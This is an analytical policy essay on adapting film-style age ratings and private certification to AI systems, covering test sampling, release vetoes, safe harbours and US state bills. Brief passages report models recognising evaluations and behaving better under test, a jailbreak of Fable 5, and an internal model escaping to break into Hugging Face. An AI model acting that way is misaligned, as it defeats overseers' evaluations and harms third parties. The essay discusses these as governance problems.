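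An AI service changes far more often than a film. The developer can replace the underlying model, rewrite its hidden instructions, adjust the filters or add a tool such as web search, and users may not notice. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that some of ChatGPT's replies to the same prompts changed sharply around the launch of its teen version. Anthropic's Fable 5 changed more openly when it returned after the government-ordered shutdown of June 2026. According to the Cato Institute, it came back with new guardrails that limit what it can do and pass more requests to weaker models. A rating from early June would have been out of date after these changes.

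To copy CARA's rule exactly, a developer would have to submit the whole service, including its instructions, filters, tools and the rules for switching between models. The assessor would keep a copy, or a digital fingerprint of one, and every change would need a new rating. If a full assessment takes four weeks and the developer updates the service every two, the service will have changed twice by the time the assessor publishes a rating. A strict rule would also stop a developer from fixing a dangerous fault until the assessor had approved the fix. If the new version fell into a different category, the service would have to go offline for 90 days, CARA's usual gap between versions.

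An AI rater could handle changes after release by rating a dated version with a stated list of tools and settings, and giving the rating an expiry date. The developer could make repairs at once, and the rater could rerun a fixed set of prompts after each update and repeat the full assessment only if the results moved by more than an agreed amount. CARA already allows some variation, since a distributor may release two versions of a film at the same time if both are in the same rating category. The AI scheme would depend on developers reporting their changes honestly. It would work better for a homework tutor sold to schools, which its developer has reasons to keep stable, than for a general assistant that gains new tools every month.

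Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The original file never changes, so a rater could check a copy against it, as CARA can with a film. But anyone can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards without telling the rater. The rating would still be accurate for the original file, but the public could learn little from it about the versions in use.

### Testers see only a sample

At least five raters watch all of a two-hour film. No one can read every reply a chatbot might give, so testers send it some prompts and estimate how it would respond to others.

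If each test prompt is an independent random draw from ordinary use, and a system fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that a test of *n* prompts finds no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A test of 4,000 prompts, about the size of the Institute's test of ChatGPT for Teens, would have about a 67% chance (0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰) of finding no failure in a system that fails once in 10,000 prompts. If the public sends that system 10 million prompts a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day.

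The table shows the same calculation for other failure rates and for a test of 12,000 prompts, which is roughly the size of the hidden half of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark.

| Failure rate | Chance that 4,000 prompts find no failure | Chance that 12,000 prompts find no failure | Failures per day in 10 million prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | Less than 0.001% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 67% | 30% | 1,000 |
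| 1 in 100,000 | 96% | 89% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.6% | 98.8% | 10 |

A perfect score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A tester who finds no failures in *n* prompts can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 4,000 prompts, that is about 1 in 1,300. To have a 95% chance of catching a failure that happens once in 100,000 prompts, the tester would need about 300,000 prompts, and a person or program would have to judge every reply.

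How much this matters depends on the failure. Few people would mind one rude answer in 100,000, but one usable set of instructions for a biological weapon could be disastrous. Small tests are enough to find common failures, such as ChatGPT leaving crisis resources out of many of its replies to teenagers.

Testers can also do much better than random sampling by choosing prompts that are likely to cause trouble. If their prompts trigger that 1-in-10,000 failure a hundred times as often as ordinary ones, a test of 4,000 prompts is practically certain to find it. But this works only for failures the testers thought to look for. Sexton (2026) describes one case in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way. Anthropic said it had tested Fable 5 with government officials, who assured the company that the model was safe, but another company then found a jailbreak, a way around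 the model's guardrails. Attackers also make the average failure rate a poor guide to the danger, because one person who finds a working method can share it with everyone else.

Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, as OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported, so they may behave better in tests than in use.

Video games offer a partial precedent, because the ESRB also relies on publishers to send the most extreme footage and can fine those that hide it. An AI rater could similarly require developers to hand over the worst results of their own tests. But fines for concealment can only bring out faults that someone has already found. Somebody at the games company wrote the hidden scene in *San Andreas*, whereas an AI developer may not know what its model will do.

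### Harm to people who never chose the product

A PG-13 rating helps a parent decide whether a child should see a film. The rating works because the person who reads it can protect the person at risk.

Many people harmed by AI have nobody in that position. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes several such cases. People have used AI to make sexualised fake images of women and girls. Other systems profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, flag workers for discipline without good reason, or scan faces in public without consent. The committee adds that people often don't know AI is affecting them. A label on the profiling software might inform the prison service that buys it, but the prisoners would never see the label.

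A label might even attract the wrong users, since somebody who wants to make sexualised images could treat an adults-only rating as a recommendation. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told the Commons that pre-release analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million such images, according to Westminster Brief. Dodds had also signed an open letter in February 2026 in which MPs argued that waiting until after launch was "already too late" (TheyWorkForYou, 2026). Her remark about Grok doesn't show whether better tests would have prevented the images, because the institute cannot stop a release even if it finds a serious fault.

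Harm can also come before there is a product to rate. An internal research model was mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about the incident and asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what rules there were for reporting such incidents.

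Ratings can protect bystanders indirectly if buyers care what happens to those bystanders. A public office could refuse profiling software with a poor rating for discrimination, and an app store could refuse an image generator that makes fake nudes. But an employer who wants a cheap way to discipline staff has less reason to worry that a tool is unfair than a parent has to worry that a film is violent. For harm inside an AI company, a rater could grade the company's conduct, as the Future of Life Institute does, but the rater would need much better access to learn that a system had escaped if the company kept it quiet.

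The Joint Committee on Human Rights objected that large developers are free to pass liability on to the often smaller organisations that use their systems. It argued that responsibility should fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Under such a rule, a bystander can get compensation, which a rating can't provide.

### Parents can judge films, but not dangerous capabilities

CARA's raters only have to estimate what other parents would think, so they don't need a laboratory or a security clearance. A mother who thinks a PG-13 film should have been an R differs with the raters in opinion, and her opinion is part of what they are trying to represent.

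Whether an AI model could help somebody grow a dangerous virus is a different kind of question, because it has a right answer that a panel of parents would be unlikely to find. Testing it takes specialists who know which steps are hard. They may also need a version of the model without its filters, to learn what it could do if someone got past them. Sexton wants the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security to take part in vetting, because secret information could change whether a model is judged safe to release. He thinks private auditors would find it harder than a government agency to get such information.

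Testing AI systems costs far more than rating a film. CAISI, the American government body that tests AI models, has a budget of $15 million. Sexton wants it to have at least $100 million a year.

Confidential access also makes it harder for outsiders to check the result. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Labour MP Liam Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions may protect real secrets, but readers can't tell which ones. CARA's secrecy matters less because any parent can watch the film and judge the rating for themselves.

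But specialists don't have to make the whole decision. A virologist can estimate how much help a model gives, but has no special authority on how much danger the public should accept in return for a useful product. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, argues that the government should make that decision and answer to Parliament for it. Britain has not yet defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, and the committee lists this as the first gap in its framework for AI safety. A rating body could divide the work similarly, with experts measuring what a model can do and a more representative panel deciding how to categorise it. CARA has never had to separate these jobs, because rating a film requires no measurement beyond the parents' judgement.

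### The case for power to stop a release

A company can release a product even after a private rater gives it a terrible grade. If the product is a film, many distributors would lose cinemas, and parents could keep their children at home. Neither response is much use against an AI model that helps attackers shut down a hospital's computers.

In a report published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises the AI Security Institute but points out that the institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. Cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that a company will act if it disagrees with the institute's view that a model is unsafe. Such disagreement is the strongest reason for a legal power to restrict or halt deployment, since voluntary testing tends to work until acting on the results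 would be against the company's interests. The lack of this power is one of ten gaps that the committee wants the government to close.

It also calls for stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall the copies of an open-weight model it has published. CARA can revoke a film's rating and have cinemas withdraw every rated copy, and even if it acts too late, the damage is limited to what some children saw. A rater who discovers that a published model can help make a weapon has no comparable remedy.

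British law could do only part of this. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could perhaps block a hosted service for British customers, but it couldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had already rejected "a bill for the sake of doing a bill" in September, as Breese reported in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (2026). He argued that Britain has too few data centres to build superintelligence and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Both points concern building models in Britain, but most of the problem is models that other countries build and British people use.

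The government's tone has since changed. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that humans must stay in control of AI, and set out principles that include rapid reporting of incidents, independent experts checking how developers manage risk, and being able to intervene when AI goes wrong. He suggested the experts might work inside the companies. The day before, the AI Security Institute had written to him that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham's principles leave open whether a government could stop a release.

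Sexton argues that the United States checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and should do the same with the most powerful AI models. Cars are a weak precedent compared with medicines, because American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet crash-safety rules. Sexton would have an independent body decide whether each frontier model is safe before its release, and would keep any model that failed off the market.

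Sexton's best evidence for such a law is how the government acted without one. On 12 June 2026, after officials heard about the jailbreak, it issued an export-control order against Fable 5 without a systematic evaluation showing that Fable was more dangerous than other models. It treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently, though Sexton considers the two models similarly capable. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made Fable safe. Sexton thinks the White House already has a veto over AI releases, and that Congress should replace it with a process that companies can predict.

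### The case against prior approval

The Cato Institute draws a different lesson from the same events. It expects any agency with power over releases to face three problems. The companies it regulates may come to influence it (regulatory capture), politicians may use it against companies they dislike, and developers may not know what approval requires. Cato thinks the risk of political retaliation is especially high for AI because people use it to produce speech.

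The Fable order illustrates the last two problems. It barred foreign nationals from using the model, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the model down for everyone, including businesses around the world that depended on it. According to Cato, the government relied on verbal evidence, with no report from an expert evaluation, and nobody had suggested beforehand that it might use export controls in this way.

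Film history supports some of these fears, since some of the Dallas board members who restricted *Viva Maria* had not watched it. Officials who can block a product before release may not need a good reason, because the producer bears the cost of delay while the officials decide.

Sexton accepts that speed is a further difficulty, since developers release new models every few months while the Food and Drug Administration can take years over a decision. He also accepts that an agency under the president could repeat the Fable episode. He therefore wants decisions to block a model to have time limits and to be reversible where possible. He would also give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access to new models before the public.

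Cato and Sexton are closer than their positions suggest. Cato calls approval modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's "deeply flawed", yet admits that it at least requires technical grounds and allows appeals, which the White House's informal process does not. Cato also wants Congress to write a narrow law that covers only significant risks and puts clear limits on officials. They mainly disagree about whether a developer should need permission for every frontier release.

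The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, would combine private assessment with government power to restrict models. The government would license private auditors, known as Independent Verification Organizations. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the secretary of commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Leaving that decision to a public official is also safer under the law on delegation. Sexton objects that nobody would have to decide before release whether to block a model, and that auditors who depend on AI companies for their fees might approve too much.

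The legal power to block a model doesn't make tests more accurate. An agency that runs 4,000 prompts will miss rare failures as often as a private rater does, and it may also block a harmless model. That is a reason to keep the power narrow. A government could reserve it for models with evidence of catastrophic capabilities, especially when the developer plans to publish the weights, and could accept the burden of promptly justifying any ban in court, as the Supreme Court required of film censors in *Freedman*. For most other faults, a bad rating and a repair are enough, because the developer can still fix the product.

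### Where the film model still fits

AI products for children fit the film-rating model best. The user is the person at risk, a parent often chooses or pays for the product, and many of the main concerns, such as sexual content, violence and swearing, are ones film raters already judge. When these faults are common enough to bother parents, they are also easier to find in a test of a few thousand prompts. The table compares several uses.

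| AI use | Who is most at risk | Who can judge the risk | Would a film-style rating help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storytelling app for young children | The child using it | Parents | Yes |
| Homework tutor | The pupil | Parents for content, teachers for accuracy | Yes, for content |
| Companion chatbot for teenagers | The teenager | Parents for romance and language, clinicians for crises | Partly |
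| Image generator | The user and the people in the images | Parents for what children see, lawyers and police for abuse | Only for the user |
| Software that profiles workers or prisoners | People who did not choose it | Specialists in discrimination | Very little |
| Frontier model that could help make weapons | Anyone | Specialists with confidential access | Very little |

A storytelling app also avoids some of the trouble with updates. Its developer could keep the same model for a year, turn off web access and send any new version back to the rater, because few six-year-olds care about having the latest features.

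Film-style ratings are harder to apply to general assistants that children also use. Cinema staff can ask for identification at the door, but OpenAI's age-prediction system failed to spot testers posing as young teenagers on adult accounts. A rating for the teen version would not have protected a real 13-year-old using one of those accounts.

Companion chatbots need more than one kind of judge. Parents are well placed to decide whether a chatbot should flirt with a 15-year-old, but they are less likely to know which messages from a depressed teenager warrant a referral to a crisis hotline, so the Institute asked psychiatrists.

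## What could make AI companies heed a rating when no licence depends on it?

AI has no single outlet that could back a rating the way cinemas back CARA's. But app stores, cloud hosts, payment companies, insurers and large buyers can each refuse an AI company something it wants. Several refused AI products or customers in 2025 and 2026, though none appears to have acted on an outside body's safety rating. Legislators have instead tried rewarding companies that accept an assessment, usually with some protection in court.

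### App stores

Apple and Google control which apps most people can install on their phones. Their stores base an app's age rating largely on the developer's answers to a questionnaire. In July 2025 Apple added 13+, 16+ and 18+ ratings and told developers to consider what a chatbot in their app might produce. That month xAI's Grok app still carried a 12+ rating, although it offered an animated companion that talked about sex with users.

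Apple and Google do remove apps from their stores. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found dozens of apps in the two stores that could digitally undress people in photographs, and both companies removed some of them. The same month, three senators asked the companies to remove Grok and X because Grok was producing sexualised images of real people, but both apps stayed. A store loses little by refusing an obscure app, whereas removing X would have angered millions of users and a powerful owner.

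A large AI company can also do without app stores, because people can use its chatbot in a browser. DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores in January 2025 after the country's privacy regulator questioned how the company handled personal data. Anyone could still download the weights of DeepSeek's model, and Microsoft was offering the model to its cloud customers.

A control on the device could cover websites as well as apps. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) proposes that Congress require phones and computers to offer a "child flag". A parent would switch it on once, and any app or website with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block the child. Ambrose, who works for a technology-policy think tank, prefers this to making every user prove their age. California passed a related law in 2025 that will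 have devices send apps the user's age bracket. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

If the law let an independent rating decide which chatbots count as age-restricted, the flag would work much like the V-chip in television sets. It would protect only children whose parents had switched it on, and only on sites that complied with it.

### Cloud hosts and payment companies

Cloud hosts rent out the computers on which many AI models run, and they sometimes turn customers away. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its cloud. A host could similarly refuse to serve a developer with a terrible safety rating.

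A cloud host probably wouldn't refuse to run a big AI company's models over a rating. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so these hosts would be hurting their own investments. Google and xAI also run models in their own data centres.

Payment companies have been stricter, at least about sex. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, lost its card processor because it allowed explicit AI images. It had already banned models made to depict real people, partly because of pressure from payment companies. The site stayed online and looked for other ways to take payments. Losing card payments would hurt a subscription service far more than a free chatbot.

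None of these companies can stop someone from publishing a model's weights. A hosting site can refuse the file, but the developer can put it on its own server or a file-sharing network, as Mistral did with a model in 2023.

### Insurers

An insurer can refuse to cover a company that has not passed an assessment, or charge it more. Many insurers have instead avoided covering AI altogether. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

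The startup AIUC links insurance to AIUC-1, its auditing standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks and don't only answer questions). ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, obtained insurance for its agents in early 2026 after certification under AIUC-1. Linking certification to insurance could partly solve the problem of lenient assessors, since insurers lose money if bad products pass.

But insurers care only about claims they would have to pay. An insurer with a $50 million limit on a policy loses no more from a $5 billion disaster than from a $50 million accident. Large developers can also set aside their own money for claims, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly considered doing in 2025.

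### Governments and companies as buyers

Buyers can refuse a product for any lawful reason. Australia's government and several American states banned DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025 because they feared for data security. Some companies already ask suppliers for certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, expects public schools and health-care purchasers to be among the first to prefer verified products. Its representative, Lauren Wilson, told Ohio legislators this in March 2026, according to an automated hearing summary by Citizen Portal. Fathom is an interested party, but its forecast is plausible. A school district that buys a homework tutor for 50,000 pupils can make a rating a condition of the contract, and a supplier that doesn't meet the condition loses the sale. The requirement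 would not apply to the free chatbot that the same pupils use at home.

Governments may also use their buying power for other purposes, and a developer can lose government customers for keeping tighter limits on its models. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge suspended the order the following month.

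### False claims of certification

The FTC, like state attorneys general, can act against companies that lie about a rating. It has also used this power against certifiers themselves:

- In 2011 it accused the seller of "Tested Green" environmental certificates of issuing them to more than 100 customers without testing anything.
- In 2014 TRUSTe, which put privacy seals on websites, agreed to pay $200,000 to settle charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual checks.

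Accuracy claims about AI have led to similar cases. In 2025 the FTC settled with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although the detector was 53% accurate in tests on ordinary writing.

ProMarket cites the Texas settlement with Pieces Technology as evidence that states already have the authority they need. Pieces had advertised that its tool for summarising hospital records made fewer than one severe error per 100,000. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error, so an attorney general could reasonably ask to see the tests.

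These laws make a certificate more believable, but they don't give a company a reason to get one. They may slightly discourage companies from getting one, because advertising a certificate exposes a company to lawsuits that an uncertified competitor avoids.

### Dean Ball's safe harbour

A safe harbour gives companies a reason to join a rating scheme. US children's privacy law has one that relies on private bodies. The FTC approves programmes run by organisations such as the ESRB, and a website that follows an approved programme's rules counts as complying with the federal ones. In 2021 the FTC removed one operator, Aristotle, from its approved list after warning that it might not be monitoring its members properly.

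Dean Ball, a policy researcher who went on to advise the White House on AI, proposed something similar for frontier developers in 2025. It would work as follows:

1. A legislature authorises a government commission to license private standards bodies that have the necessary expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer that wants to take part chooses one of these bodies, which certifies that the developer meets its published safety and security standards.
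3. The body audits the developer about once a year.
4. While certified, the developer is protected from tort claims, which are civil lawsuits for harm, when the harm comes from a customer's misuse of its models.
5. The body can withdraw the certificate if the developer stops complying.
6. The commission periodically audits each body and decides whether to renew its licence. If it revokes the licence for negligence, every developer that the body certified loses its protection.

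If a fraudster used a certified model to steal $2 million, the victims could sue the fraudster but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares this with the telephone system, where victims cannot sue the phone company over a swindler's call.

The protection does not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. If a model escaped during internal testing and broke into another company's computers, as happened at Hugging Face, that company could still sue. Ball also suggests that lawmakers could weaken or remove the protection for very large harms, such as property damage above $500 million.

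Ball prefers several competing private bodies to one central regulator, because they could keep up with the technology and interest groups would have no single agency to capture. Competition also lets developers shop for a lenient body. Step 6 is the main safeguard against this, because a developer that chooses a careless body could lose its protection even if it did nothing else wrong. But revocation would punish careful clients too, so a commission might hesitate to use it against a body that had certified half the industry.

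### Regulatory markets are compulsory

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) also proposes that licensed private bodies compete, but under its plan companies could not opt out. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first published the idea in 2019.

They think ordinary regulation fails in one of two ways. Government lacks the skill and speed to write good technical rules, but if industry writes them, unelected companies end up making choices about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for efficiency.

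Their solution is for government to decide what results it wants and leave the methods to private regulators. It might set a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions for banks that use AI, or forbid hiring systems that put protected groups at an unjustified disadvantage. A private regulator gets a licence by showing that its methods achieve the required result, and government keeps auditing it. Every company covered by the law must then buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one. A bank, for example, could choose the regulator with the best software for checking transactions automatically.

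Under this plan, the law requires companies to heed the assessor, so it is closer to licensing than to film ratings, even though private firms do the daily work. Hadfield and Clark do not claim that it suits every problem. It should work best where results are frequent and measurable. A government can compare fraud rates at banks under two regulators after a few months, but it can't wait for several AI catastrophes to find out which regulator was too lenient.

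### California's SB 813

In California, state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed a version of the safe harbour, but most of it was later removed. As introduced, the bill let the attorney general approve private certifiers. Certification gave a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The defence went further than Ball's because it covered the developer's own negligence, and anyone who used the certified system could rely on it too.

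The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer under the bill. Certifiers would also have audited their own independence. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that it was one of the few organisations likely to qualify as a certifier.

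McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume a certified developer had taken due care until the injured person produced evidence to the contrary. A later version dropped the presumption too, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

Governor Newsom signed a reduced version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Nobody has to hire one to develop or sell AI. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

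### Other American bills

Ohio's bill keeps the presumption that California dropped. It applies only if the injury came from a risk that the verifier was licensed to check and had checked (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). A plaintiff could overcome it only with clear and convincing evidence that one of several listed kinds of company misconduct, such as hiding a known risk from the verifier, had caused the injury. That is a much harder test than the one California considered in 2025.

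| Measure | Status | Must developers take part? | Main provision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | No | State recognises verifiers; an audit counts as evidence in court |
| Ohio HB 628 | Hearings in March 2026, no sign of passage | No | Presumption against liability for verified systems |
| Virginia SB 384 and HB 797 | Signed April 2026 | Not applicable | A legislative commission studies the idea |
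| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Enacted 2026 | Pilot only | State may approve up to five verifiers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Yes, if large | Annual independent audit |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Introduced July 2026, no sign of passage | Yes, if large | Annual audits; licensed verifiers assess the largest developers |

Virginia's law came first and only orders a study, though Fathom (2026) celebrated it as a landmark. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) went further with a pilot that researchers must evaluate. Their evaluation could produce the first real evidence on whether companies use such verifiers.

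Illinois now requires some AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large developers, but did not require these audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a summary of the findings (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law. It is still not a licence, because an auditor's report cannot block a model.

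The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require assessment by licensed verifiers only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Smaller frontier developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. A licensed verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This judgment goes well beyond measurement, and it would let a private firm make the kind of choice about values that Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to make.

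### How much protection should a certificate buy?

The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought the original SB 813 required too little in exchange for legal protection. Once certified, a developer would have had little financial reason to look for new dangers. A business using the system would have had a reason not to look, because ignorance would help it show that any harm was unintentional. The state's trial lawyers added that courts can already consider a company's compliance with good standards, so a company with a good audit did not need special protection.

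However, weaker protection from lawsuits attracts fewer companies. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, an expected cost of $10 million, and an assessment costs $2 million. The assessment pays for itself only if it cuts that expected cost by at least a fifth. Ohio's presumption might do that, but California's final rule probably would not, since a developer could already show a jury its audit.

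Strong protection from lawsuits also weakens insurers as gatekeepers. If injured people can't sue a certified developer, its insurer has fewer claims to pay and less reason to check how the developer behaves.

Ball's limits seem a better compromise than either version of the California bill. They give developers valuable protection from claims over customers' misuse but leave them responsible for their own recklessness. Victims of misuse would still often go uncompensated, because fraudsters and hackers seldom have enough money to pay them. A legislature could reduce that problem by requiring certified developers to contribute to a compensation fund.

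### Checking the assessors

The California Senate Judiciary Committee also predicted that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. The final law lets a verifier charge market rates but forbids fees that depend on the result. A verifier that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

Some assessors also need expensive help from the companies they examine. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that the testing organisation METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models while investigating OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in. A public or pooled fund would be a safer way to pay for such access, though this case doesn't show that METR was lenient.

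Governments can threaten to revoke an assessor's licence. Ohio's attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a system it had verified caused material harm of the kind the verifier was meant to prevent. That should make verifiers careful, but it might also frighten good ones away, since even a thorough test can miss a rare failure. The FRONTIER Act has a better rule, which gives verifiers a reason to report faults. A verifier whose client's model turns out to be unsafe keeps its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make.

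Ohio's bill would let a verifier change its standards as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would then have six months to object. The verifier could therefore verify systems under looser rules for months. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, an earlier federal draft from June 2026 would have given verifiers a liability shield of their own. That would have made it harder for injured people to hold a careless verifier to account.

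### When a voluntary scheme becomes compulsory

The California Chamber of Commerce raised the opposite worry. It asked whether SB 813's standards would be advice or "de facto regulatory benchmarks" adopted without the usual safeguards for regulations, in comments quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A witness gave Ohio's legislators a similar warning about their bill, according to Citizen Portal's *Testifier urges guardrails as committee weighs voluntary AI governance*, another automated summary.

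AI companies could have reason to heed a rating without any new law. An insurer might demand the certificate, a school district might write it into a contract, and a lawyer might ask a jury why the developer never had its chatbot assessed. Under California's law, failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability, but a lawyer could still ask the jury that question.

This objection is partly that AI companies would heed the ratings, as independent film producers heed CARA's, but that is what the scheme is meant to achieve. Companies could ignore a rating that no buyer, insurer or court cared about.

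The objection is stronger when it concerns small companies and the people who write the standards. A $200,000 assessment could put a startup out of business. TechNet, a technology trade group, shares Frazier's worry about conflicting state standards. The final version of SB 813 partly addresses these concerns by directing the agency to consult startups and accept equivalent audits where practicable. Copying CARA's sliding fees would also be sensible.
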